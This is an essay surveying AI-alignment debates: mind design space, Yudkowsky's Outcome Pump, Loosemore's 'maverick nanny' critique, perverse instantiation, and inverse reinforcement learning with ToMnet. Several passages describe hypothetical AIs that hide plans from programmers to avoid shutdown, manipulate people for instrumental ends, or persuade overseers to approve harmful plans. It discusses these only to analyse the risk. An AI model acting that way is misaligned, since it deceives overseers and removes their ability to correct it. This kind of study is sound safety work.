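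In the comments on the essay about the design space, one reader argued that minds owe more to culture than to genes, and that a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would be a sort of smart wolf. Another reader reversed the example. A wolf cub raised by Einsteins would not become a physicist, because its brain could not learn what they taught.

So a good upbringing is not enough by itself, but a machine's response to people need not be inborn. Suppose the household robot tips the half-finished jigsaw into its box, and the owner is dismayed. A child who did this might feel ashamed without anyone having arranged it. The robot's designers have to make her dismay change its later behaviour, for example by using her reaction as a training signal, but they can do this without copying a human brain. They would still have to find out what the robot had learned, which might be to respect other people's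 projects or only to keep away from that table.

### Two to the trillionth

In the best-known passage of the essays, Yudkowsky considers only the minds that somebody could fully specify in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or less. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so there are about two to the trillionth power of them, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. A claim that *all* these minds have some property therefore has two to the trillionth chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* has it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

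The figure is an upper limit, because most strings of bits don't specify a mind, and many of the rest specify the same mind in different ways. This hardly matters to the argument, because even if only one string in two to the power of a billion specified a distinct mind, there would still be two to the power of 999 billion minds.

A claim with many chances to be false is likely to be false if those chances are independent. If every mind had its own one-in-a-billion chance of being an exception to some rule, the rule would almost certainly have exceptions. But minds can all obey a rule for the same reason, and then their number makes no difference. All triangles have three sides by definition, for example, so looking at more of them doesn't make finding a four-sided one more likely.

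One commenter gave a counterexample from computer science. The halting problem is to determine, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that some mind, itself specified as a program, always answered correctly. Then somebody could write a second program that runs this mind to predict the second program's own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the mind predicts that it will stop and stopping if the mind predicts that it will run forever. The mind is wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption. The same construction works against every computable mind, so none of the two to the trillionth minds in Yudkowsky's trillion-bit collection can solve the halting problem.

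The commenter anticipated the reply that this is equally true of rocks, so we learn nothing from it about minds in particular. He therefore offered another candidate, that every mind changes its internal state in response to some input, which he said rocks do not. The claim about rocks is doubtful, since they warm up in the sun. He suggested that there might be more useful generalisations of this kind.

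Another reader answered, correctly, that Yudkowsky had qualified his claim. He wrote that there is a possible mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property", which excludes solving the halting problem. With that qualification, the passage is a sensible warning that anyone who asserts that all minds are curious, kind, or interested in people has the burden of explaining what would make them so. But such an explanation might exist, and the large number of possible minds doesn't rule it out.

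The passage also gives no information about which minds people will build, since they will not pick one at random. When MinibearRex (2012) reopened the essay for discussion on the website LessWrong, the commenter stcredzero asked about the smaller set of AIs that human researchers could invent in the near future. Those AIs might be unusually human or unusually strange compared with the whole space. Turning the count into a forecast would require assigning probabilities to the possible minds, which Yudkowsky did not do here.

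The 2006 chapter itself contains the best argument against treating the whole space as a guide to what engineers will produce. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program performs multiplication, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they can choose a design they understand and don't have to predict what arbitrary designs will do. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers likewise to select a particular system that they had sound reasons to expect would have good effects. He feared they would instead keep adding algorithms without knowing why they worked, and only vaguely expect the result to be friendly. Modern neural networks are worryingly close to that description, since their weights are set by training and not designed individually. But training doesn't pick at random from the space of minds either,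 especially when it consists of predicting what humans have written.

### Whether "mind" is a useful word

Several readers doubted that mind design space was a clear enough idea to argue from. A commenter called poke asked whether there was any reason to believe the space existed. Another commenter answered that it exists in the same sense as the set of all integers, as a useful abstraction. That answer seems right but incomplete, because it is harder to tell whether something is a mind than whether it is an integer.

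The difficulty came up in a discussion of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Yudkowsky suggested that it might be a powerful optimisation process that people would not recognise as a mind, and called it "awfully stupid" because it could not even recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked for a proof. Yudkowsky pointed to an old discussion of a cut-down version that a computer could run. Legg agreed that this version could probably be made to fail, but said that the claim about AIXI was still only an opinion.

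Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky counts human brains as minds, excludes natural selection and leaves AIXI uncertain, so readers have to rely on his hunches to know where the boundary is. The commenter proposed giving up the word "mind". Yudkowsky was concerned instead that people protect a favourite generalisation by defining anything that violates it as not a mind. Both complaints are reasonable, because a claim about all minds can become true or false depending on what one agrees to count as a mind. A forecast about a particular machine doesn't have this problem, since someone can study whether a household robot will leave the jigsaw alone without settling whether the robot has a mind.

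Other readers accepted that the space of possible minds is large but thought that intelligent minds would occupy only a small part of it. Will Newsome argued that all capable optimisers must approximate the same rules of rational decision, that any intelligent system needs curiosity, and that social species will tend to discover the benefits of cooperation. He also expected egalitarianism and altruism to be convergent to some extent. This is a version of the clustering claim, and the size of the space doesn't refute it, because all the intelligent minds in even an enormous space could lie close together. The case for curiosity is fairly strong, because a learner that never seeks new information will not learn much. The case for altruism is weaker, because cooperation benefits creatures of similar power who meet repeatedly, and a superintelligence may have no equals to meet. One of Newsome's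 critics added that selfishness, or loyalty to one's own group at the expense of others, could be just as stable. Newsome admitted that his arguments were a scattershot version of a "mountain of intuitions".

The commenter who had raised Einstein's clone among wolves gave a different reason to expect resemblance. If brain-based designs turned out to be the most practical route to general AI, it would be silly not to expect them to have human qualities. This objection requires only evidence about how people will build a mind, not a claim about minds in general.

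### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out formally. One can reconstruct it as follows.

1. Complex inherited machinery is nearly uniform within a sexually reproducing species, so human minds have the same basic design.
2. People predict one another largely by using their own minds as models, and this works because of the common design.
3. The method is unreliable for minds that work differently.
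4. An artificial mind need not have the human design, because the possible designs vary far more than human minds do.
5. *Conclusion:* if we know only that something is intelligent, we may not assume that it will think or want as people do.

The conclusion follows from the third and fourth premises. The first two explain why the mistake is tempting, but the argument doesn't need them. If razib and Tyler are right that humans differ more than Yudkowsky thought, people are even less entitled to use themselves as models for a machine. Newsome's objection is more serious because it challenges the fourth premise. If every route to high intelligence led to roughly human motives, something's intelligence would be good evidence about what it wanted.

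Yudkowsky writes in the chapter that the size of mind design space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". This is true if anthropomorphism means assuming from the start that a mind is humanlike. It would be an overstatement if it also ruled out concluding that a particular system resembles a person in some respect, based on evidence about how it works.

The conclusion also applies to pessimists. Yudkowsky mocks the inference that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The inference leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake one. His first serious example of this fallacy is the argument that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could. He next gives the hopeful version, in which the AI cures diseases. He also objects to the claim that friendly AI is impossible, because that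 is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice.

Readers might be tempted to add two more conclusions:

6. The artificial minds that people build will in fact be unlike human minds.
7. An artificial mind unlike ours would fail to understand human goals.

Neither follows. The sixth needs a premise about how people choose and train their systems. The seventh needs the premise that an AI, like a person, can predict people only by using itself as a model.

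Yudkowsky did not believe that premise. In the 2006 chapter, he complains that the word "superintelligence" makes people think of something brilliant at chess or mathematics, when they should also think of something "far better than humans at predicting and manipulating human social situations". His "Sympathetic Minds" (January 2009) distinguishes empathy, by which he means predicting another mind by imitating it, from sympathy, which means being moved by what the other feels. He imagines an agent that has no use for either, because it wants only to make paperclips, and that is not yet powerful enough to ignore humans. It studies people as it would any other part of its environment, learns what makes them well disposed towards it, and does those things as long as they help it get paperclips. In the terms used here, this agent understands human goals very well but has not adopted them.

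The essays come closest to the opposite view in a passage in "Humans in Funny Suits" about an alien with no sense of humour, who watches a Marx Brothers film and has no idea what is going on or why anybody would want to see it. The remark about scientific lifetimes supports this view less than it might seem to. A human brain ought to be as baffling to an alien as the alien's brain is to us, but a superintelligence might quickly do the equivalent of many lifetimes of science, and it would not have to unravel the whole brain to make useful predictions. With enough films and recordings of audiences, the alien could learn to predict when people laugh, even though it would never find the films funny itself.

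The jigsaw is an easier case for a robot than the Marx Brothers, because the robot could learn from records of many households that owners complain when somebody clears a jigsaw away. It would start to have difficulty with objects and situations unlike any in the records. A human guest can still ask herself how she would feel in those situations, and she will often be right because she is built like the owner. The robot has to extend what it learned from other cases, and we can't infer from the size of mind design space how well it would do that.

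## Whether a superintelligence would know what we meant, 2007 to 2017

In November 2007, some months before he drew his maps of mind design space, Yudkowsky published a story about a wish that goes wrong. Over the next ten years, people argued about AI goals largely through similar stories about genies, nannies and paperclip factories. The dispute shifted from how alien a machine would be to whether it would know what people meant by their instructions.

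### A mother in a burning building

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine. You choose a reset probability for each possible outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until an outcome occurs without triggering a reset. If you set the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails and then toss a fair coin, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

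Because the pump can't take requests in English, you show it a photograph of your mother, use its scanners to pick out her body, and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This meets your request because it rapidly increases her distance from the centre.

If you add a clause against explosions, your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could add more clauses, against the walls crumbling until no building is left, or against somebody carrying out her body after the fire, but each clause prevents only one way of getting her out of the building. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how many ways there are because they never consider the ones they would find appalling.

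The clauses also omit most of what you want. You want your mother unburnt and preferably not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky asks whether you would give up a convicted murderer's life to save hers, or every copy of Bach's "Little Fugue in G Minor", and whether it matters if she has only eighteen months to live. You have probably never thought about these trades, so you could not have listed your answers in advance.

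Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". All the judgments you would make have a finite description length, the number of bits needed to specify them in a given language, but that length could still be large. He does not estimate it, and the story illustrates his claim but does not prove it.

One reader objected that firemen rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw people out of them, and that the pump only changes the probabilities of events that could have happened anyway. Suppose a rescue has a one in ten chance and such an explosion one in a million. The explosion becomes likelier only if your settings favour it over a rescue by a factor of more than 100,000. If you treated every outcome in which she was outside within twenty minutes as equally good, the firemen would almost certainly rescue her. Yudkowsky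 also describes settings that maximise the result, and with those the explosion may well be likelier. So an incomplete wish is most dangerous when something powerful optimises it hard, and a milder optimiser might do well enough with the same wish.

The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anybody. Other writers replaced it with a superintelligence, which made the story harder to believe.

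### The nanny who ought to know better

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, imagined a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness. Rewiring people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars might be easier for it than building them a utopia. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus gave a similar example in the *New Yorker*, in which a machine puts people on an intravenous dopamine drip.

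Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that such stories describe an impossible character, a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop that still believes benevolence might mean forcing people into jars. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

The objection is strongest when one considers what the nanny must know to succeed. It has to hide its plan from its programmers because they would switch it off if they heard about the jars, and to predict that, it must know that people don't want to live in jars. The competence that lets it outwit people would also let it work out what they want. Loosemore had earlier remarked that a machine too confused to tell pleasure from a compulsory drip would also fail to realise that a million amps would fry its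 own circuits.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that filled the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces because its goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had described an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

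Alexander Kruel, a blogger who spent years criticising MIRI's arguments, argued that each generation of software has been better than the last at working out what users mean and doing it, partly because people stop using programs that are bad at it. He thought it implausible that software would keep improving until it understood people superhumanly well and then become catastrophically worse than any earlier program at doing what users meant.

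Loosemore also tries to find where the nanny's reasoning breaks down. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan must be the result of an error, the story works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. But a competent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain mistakes, and that it cut its searches short for lack of time. It should therefore suspect any conclusion about human happiness that practically every human rejects. Loosemore says that the stories rely on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine treats its conclusions as final even though it knows it makes mistakes.

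This is a good argument about a machine that receives an English sentence and tries to work out what it means. People determine what "happiness" means by how they use the word, so a machine that disagrees with all of them about the jars has misunderstood the word. The argument is weaker for a machine whose goal does not come from interpreting anything.

### A goal set before the understanding exists

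Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in his September 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In it, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the machine must have been too stupid to understand him, too weak to help or actively hostile. Bensinger points out another possibility, that the machine understood the wish very well but had no motive to act on what the man meant.

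In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the criteria of a final goal but violates the intentions of the people who set it. If the goal is to make us smile, the machine paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence may know that nobody meant this. But its final goal is to produce smiles, so it would care about the programmers' intentions only as a means to that goal.

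Bensinger argues that to make a machine do what we mean, somebody has to express "what we mean" in code while the machine is still an early version that cannot understand the phrase. He calls this version the seed. The superintelligence that develops from it could explain exactly how its programmers should have written the seed, but too late for them to use the explanation. The machine will also judge the explanation by the goal it already has, so it will have no reason to change.

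Bostrom described the programmers' difficulty similarly. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so any definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Researchers use "value specification" to mean producing an explicit, usable function that ranks outcomes as people would. Bostrom thought writing such a function by hand was hopeless.

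Bensinger gave a further reason to expect intelligence to arrive first. A machine can learn from failed plans that its predictions were bad, and developers can easily reward it for doing better. It is much harder to set up a process that rewards it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He also suspected that working out what people mean might be thousands of separate problems, and possibly harder than ethics. A commenter replied that developers would have to solve language anyway, since a machine that couldn't hold a conversation would hardly count as generally intelligent. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that developers could not draw on an understanding of language when they set a goal. But it doesn't show that a machine with that understanding would be motivated by it.

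*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a later post on the same dispute, argues that people assume an AI's goals must be set before it learns because they fear it might improve very quickly and unpredictably. Letting it learn first would then be madness, because it could escape before anyone had given it goals. Programmers would have to set the goal without any help from the machine's own understanding. But deep networks do not appear to learn this explosively below the human level, so developers may have time to use what a system already knows about people when they shape its goals.

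A description of human preferences from scratch might be enormous. But if a system already has an accurate concept of them among a billion others, thirty bits are enough to pick it out, because two to the thirtieth power is about a billion. The developers still have to find out which concept it is and connect it to the system's choices. They could easily select a similar concept by mistake, such as what people will praise.

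### Where a machine keeps its goal

Loosemore and his opponents often had different machines in mind. Loosemore says the frightening stories assume a "Canonical Logical AI", which stores its knowledge as explicit statements with clear meanings. A separate component contains the goals and calculates how well each possible state of the world satisfies them. He contrasts this with a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, which consists of many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Most of the elements mean nothing individually, and the system holds its goals in the same distributed way as its thoughts. No single line of code can therefore ruin everything, and all the system's knowledge about people and jars can count against putting people in jars. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a generally intelligent logical machine, whereas "approximately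 seven billion" swarm intelligences, namely people, already exist.

If the household robot in the jigsaw example is built on the logical plan, its goal component might score each action by the number of objects removed from the table. Its model of the world gives a probability of 0.99 that the owner will object if it removes the half-finished jigsaw. The score doesn't include this prediction, so the robot tips the pieces into their box. It has no false beliefs and has not contradicted itself. If the owner tells it that it has made a mistake, it adds another true fact about her to its model. Knowing that it is fallible gives the robot a reason to check its count, but no reason to change what it counts.

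The same distinction answers Hibbard. An AI can have an old face-recognising network in its goal and a much better understanding of faces in its model of the world. Yudkowsky was worried about the old network. Even a million training pictures might not include a molecular smiley, and the simplest rule that fits the happy pictures might well accept one. The AI could know that a smiley is not a person and make smileys anyway, because the old network gives them a high score.

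A robot of Loosemore's second kind is more promising. It has learned "clear the table" from people, along with many associations about what they leave out on tables and why. Thinking of the jigsaw would activate reasons to leave it alone, provided that these associations help determine what the robot does, which is the point in dispute. Loosemore gives good reasons to expect such a system to be less literal, but not to expect it to be kind. People also hold their goals in a distributed, context-sensitive way, and some of them are swindlers who know exactly what their victims want.

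A distributed system can also acquire a crude goal from its training. If developers reward a network according to a simple score, it may learn to pursue something close to that score. *Foom & Doom 2*, a more recent essay, attributes the helpfulness of today's language models mainly to their imitation of people, and predicts that literal-genie failures will return as AI relies more on reinforcement learning. If that is right, the process that shapes a machine's motives matters more than whether its internal parts are logical or distributed.

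Loosemore makes a stronger argument in an exchange about safeguards. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2011 that it might be useful for an AI to contain code that compares its goals with what its programmers intended. He then warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that was supposed to ask the programmers first would rewire their brains without asking.

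Whether Loosemore is right depends on how the programmers write the rule. If the machine is told to maximise satisfaction, rewiring brains scores very well, and the machine doesn't have to ask first. If the rule is a veto, so that every plan needs approval, then rewiring brains needs approval too, and Loosemore is right. A veto is safer, but the programmers would still have to define what counts as a plan and what counts as approval, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade them to approve almost anything.

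His final prediction is the least convincing. He expects that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction between its fallibility and its rigidity, and would rebuild itself as a swarm intelligence with the checking code in a secure place. But it would use its existing goals to choose a redesign, so it might well decide to reason more flexibly yet have no reason to give its programmers more influence. Loosemore is more cautious in another version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he writes only that the redesigned AI would be "(probably) safer".

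### Machines that have to work out what they want

Bensinger and Bostrom distinguish between knowing what people want and wanting the same things. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the two may be inseparable in a machine that has to learn its own final goal.

He accepts Bostrom's view that programmers can't write out a complex goal in full, and points out that this applies even to maximising paperclips. The programmers would have to specify whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts when it couldn't hold any paper, and whether an ordinary clip still counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everybody who might have used it, into more clips. Nobody could settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn the answers.

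But learning a final goal raises a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises its goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen answers with specificationism, the view that people begin with vague ends and reason about what those ends amount to. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved and not merely changed. The standard for this kind of reasoning is coherence, a good fit among one's aims and beliefs. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be another goal.

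The next step in Petersen's argument concerns personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street works out how such a person would have to live through a character named Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen considers this incoherent and infers that a coherent agent must plan in cooperation with its later selves. Software is easy to copy and alter, so a machine will find no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor that carries on its goal.

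Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors. The machine is a successor of its designers, so their goals are at least highly relevant to working out its own, and no sharp boundary separates the designers' goals from other people's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethics, and it would make a sensible number of useful paperclips.

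The backward step is the hardest to accept. People often know what their parents hoped for them and reject it without contradicting themselves. A machine could likewise regard its designers as the cause of its goal but not as an authority on what the goal should be. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. The machine also needs some rule about what counts as evidence of its true goal. If that evidence is the paperclip company's production figures, coherent reasoning may only make the machine more effective at raising them.

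Petersen admits an important exception. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the permitted range of sizes, the machine would have nothing to learn, and we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He gets there from five claims that he thinks Bostrom accepts, plus his own claim about predecessors, and he points out that the conjunction is much less plausible than its parts. (Six independent claims that were each 82% likely would together have a probability of about 30%.)

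### Who thought it would not understand

Loosemore and Hibbard wrote as if their opponents believed a superintelligence would misunderstand people. Some of those opponents did write sentences that suggest this.

The clearest example is in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter of Muehlhauser's online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser argues that humans share a common sense because they evolved together, but that a mind that did not evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Someone who asked it for a cake would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. Read literally, this means that such a mind would not understand human goals. Yet a few paragraphs later, he accepts that an AI with a complete map of your brain could in principle compute your judgments. His main example is again the Outcome Pump, which has no mind.

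The chapter's opening anecdote doesn't help his case much. A friend in Oxford asked a virtual assistant in India to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She suggested bicycles from all over the world, then expensive local ones, then children's ones, and finally ones in need of repair. The assistant was human and shared our evolutionary history, but she seems not to have known enough about the friend's circumstances, which a machine could learn.

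In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described a "Golem Genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". Loosemore quotes this as proof that they believed in an infallible and obtuse machine. But "recognizes" is ambiguous. It could mean that the genie understands only precise specifications, or that it gives force only to them, as a court may not recognise a verbal promise even though the judge understands it.

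*AI risk, new executive summary* contains both views in neighbouring paragraphs. It appeared on the website LessWrong in spring 2014 and was probably written by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The summary warns that an AI might be "an extremely alien mind", which we can't expect to interpret things as we would. It then describes a superintelligent spam filter that "may have a perfect understanding" that its programmers didn't want it to kill everyone, but has no motivation to do as they wanted. The second passage shows that "interpret" in the first means something closer to "act on", so the first is misleading on its own. Commenters argued at length about the opposite difficulty, whether humans could ever understand the AI's goals.

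Other texts deny outright that understanding is the obstacle. Bensinger wrote that the genie should understand your meaning better than you do, and Bostrom conceded the same point in his discussion of perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter had said that a superintelligence would be far better at social prediction than any human. In May 2024, after people had begun to cite the burning building in arguments about language models, Yudkowsky added a note to the story saying it was about how much one must get a superintelligence to want, not what it could predict. A note written seventeen years later is weak evidence of what he originally meant, but it agrees with what he was writing when the story appeared.

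These writers mainly argued that a superintelligence would come to understand people too late for programmers to use that understanding in setting its goal. They did not generally argue that it would be unable to predict people. That suggestion comes mostly from loosely worded sentences in introductions for newcomers. Bostrom tried to get around the timing problem by proposing a machine that would start without a finished goal and have to learn one.

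## How a machine can infer goals from behaviour, 2000 to 2019

A machine that starts without a complete goal needs a way to find out what people want. It could ask, but it won't ask about a half-finished jigsaw if it has never considered that the jigsaw might matter. It could also watch what people do and infer what they are trying to achieve. Computer scientists have been developing methods for this since 2000. The methods don't involve empathy or require a brain like ours, so if they work, an artificial mind could understand human goals without the faculties people use to understand one another.

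### Working backwards from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. An algorithm then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that an agent's observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward function the agent was maximising. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman had posed a version of this question for control systems in 1964.

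A machine can act like an expert by copying the expert's actions, but a reward function, which describes the expert's goals, is often much shorter to state than a policy, which describes what to do in each situation. The reward function also still applies when circumstances change. A robot that copies its owner's route around the dining table will bump into things when she moves the table. If it has inferred that she takes that route to protect a jigsaw, it can work out a new route.

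Assuming that the agent acts optimally rules out many reward functions, because each action it takes must lead to at least as much reward as the alternatives. More than one always remains, including the function that gives zero reward for every action in every situation, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore described the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy before offering algorithms for choosing among them.

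This ambiguity need not matter for copying a skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A machine's competence at a skill it learned from an expert is therefore weak evidence that it has identified what the expert wanted.

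People do not always act optimally. Mario Martin notes in his lecture slides on the method that even one person is not always consistent. Later researchers mostly replaced the perfect agent with a noisy one, which usually picks better actions but sometimes worse ones.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) that people do a similar calculation when they interpret one another. In their example, a woman walking down a street stops and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that we didn't notice. An observer can choose between such explanations by judging how likely her movements would be under each one.

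Their model does this in two steps. It has a planner, the procedure by which an agent turns its goals into actions, which here picks an action with a probability that rises with the action's expected value. It then runs the planner in reverse with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right comes from the planner, and the second is the observer's prior over goals.

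The researchers tested the model on 16 people, who watched short animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. As a cover story, the researchers said that scientists had filmed members of an intelligent alien species. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. The experiment used 99 animations.

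When the wall was solid, an alien going around it could equally well have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the alien still went around, viewers thought B was a much less likely goal, because they considered what the alien would have done if it had wanted B.

Baker and colleagues compared three versions of their model with a rule of thumb. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

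| Assumption about the alien | Judging its current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may visit a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: it wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, although it involves no reasoning about the whole path. The evidence for inverse planning therefore comes mainly from a few animations in which the alien's latest moves were ambiguous but its earlier ones were not. In these, viewers who had seen the alien go around the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb gave the two about equal ratings because it didn't account for the detour.

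The correlations measure agreement with human judgements, and the researchers simplified the problem by giving the model the map, the list of possible goals and the planner. Even so, the model reproduced part of the human ability to infer goals from behaviour with a short calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may make such inferences by running their own planning in reverse, which would be a form of simulation. A machine could do the same calculation with a planner it never uses for its own decisions.

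### The jigsaw in numbers

Suppose the owner lays the dining table every evening, and the jigsaw takes up half of it. She can put the jigsaw away or squeeze the plates into the other half. The robot gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that she wants the jigsaw left where it is and that she wants it cleared. Under each hypothesis, the action that serves her goal has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.

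The robot assumes that she chooses according to

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she hardly ever makes a mistake. With β = 2, the better action gets a weight of e², or about 7.39, and the worse one gets a weight of 1. If she wants the jigsaw kept, she therefore works around it with probability 7.39 / 8.39, which is about 0.88. If she wants it cleared, she works around it with probability 0.12.

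On the first evening she works around the jigsaw. The robot's estimate of the probability that she wants it kept rises to (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12), or 0.88. She works around it again on the second evening, and the estimate rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98. The robot has learned something about her wishes without caring about the jigsaw itself.

The result depends on β. If the robot had assumed β = 0.5, the first evening would have raised the probability only to 0.62. The robot also can't learn β separately from how much she cares. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour in models of this type depends only on the product of the two. An owner who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably will act exactly the same way. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because both owners want the jigsaw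 kept.

Repeated behaviour can also make the robot overconfident. After she has worked around the jigsaw for ten evenings, the robot calculates the odds that she wants it kept as e²⁰ to 1, or roughly 485 million to 1, because its model treats each evening as a new choice with an independent chance of error. But she may want the table cleared and keep putting it off, in which case she is making the same mistake ten times. The robot could add procrastination to its hypotheses and look for behaviour that would distinguish it, such as her thanking a guest who offers to put the jigsaw away, but this works only for biases that somebody has thought of. Owain Evans and colleagues took this approach in 2015, when they inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

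### A network that learns to predict agents

In both of these methods, a human writes the planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid using a hand-written planner. They trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of other artificial agents in small grid worlds, without specifying how it should do so.

ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, as a proxy for its character. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and the third combines the two summaries to predict what the agent will do next. Because the researchers trained the network on many agents, it learned both what agents in general tend to do and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

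In one experiment, each agent had a favourite among four objects. Each step carried a small penalty for most agents and a large one for the other fifth. If an agent had once taken a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for the orange object again from anywhere. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, because the agent might have preferred that object or might have had a large step penalty. Nobody had programmed the network to separate penalties from preferences.

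"Machine Theory of Mind" also describes a version of the Sally and Anne test. An agent sees its favourite blue object but first has to visit a star some distance away. When it reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction, so if the star is far from the blue object, the agent misses the swap and heads back to the old location. ToMnet receives the whole grid, including the swap. To predict the agent correctly, it has to distinguish what happened from what the agent could have seen.

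ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and carry on as before after a distant one. But it did not learn a sharp boundary between nearby and distant swaps, and it overestimated how likely agents were to react to a swap they couldn't see. Surprisingly, it made much the same predictions when its training had included no swaps.

A later replication, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also predicted agents accurately, but the researchers attribute most of its success to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. They also contrast the millions of training examples with how easily young children learn to understand others.

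The original experiment without swaps is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, because ToMnet could not have memorised reactions to events that never occurred. But it may have learned only that agents rarely react to distant things. Following that rule would be enough to pass the test, and would also fit the blurred boundary fairly well. Researchers face the same difficulty with scrub jays that hide their food again after another bird has watched them.

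ToMnet's agents were also much simpler than people, and its input included everything they did. To get it to predict an agent's beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on the agents' own reports of where they believed the objects were. The researchers doubted this method would scale, because people reveal much less about their beliefs.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

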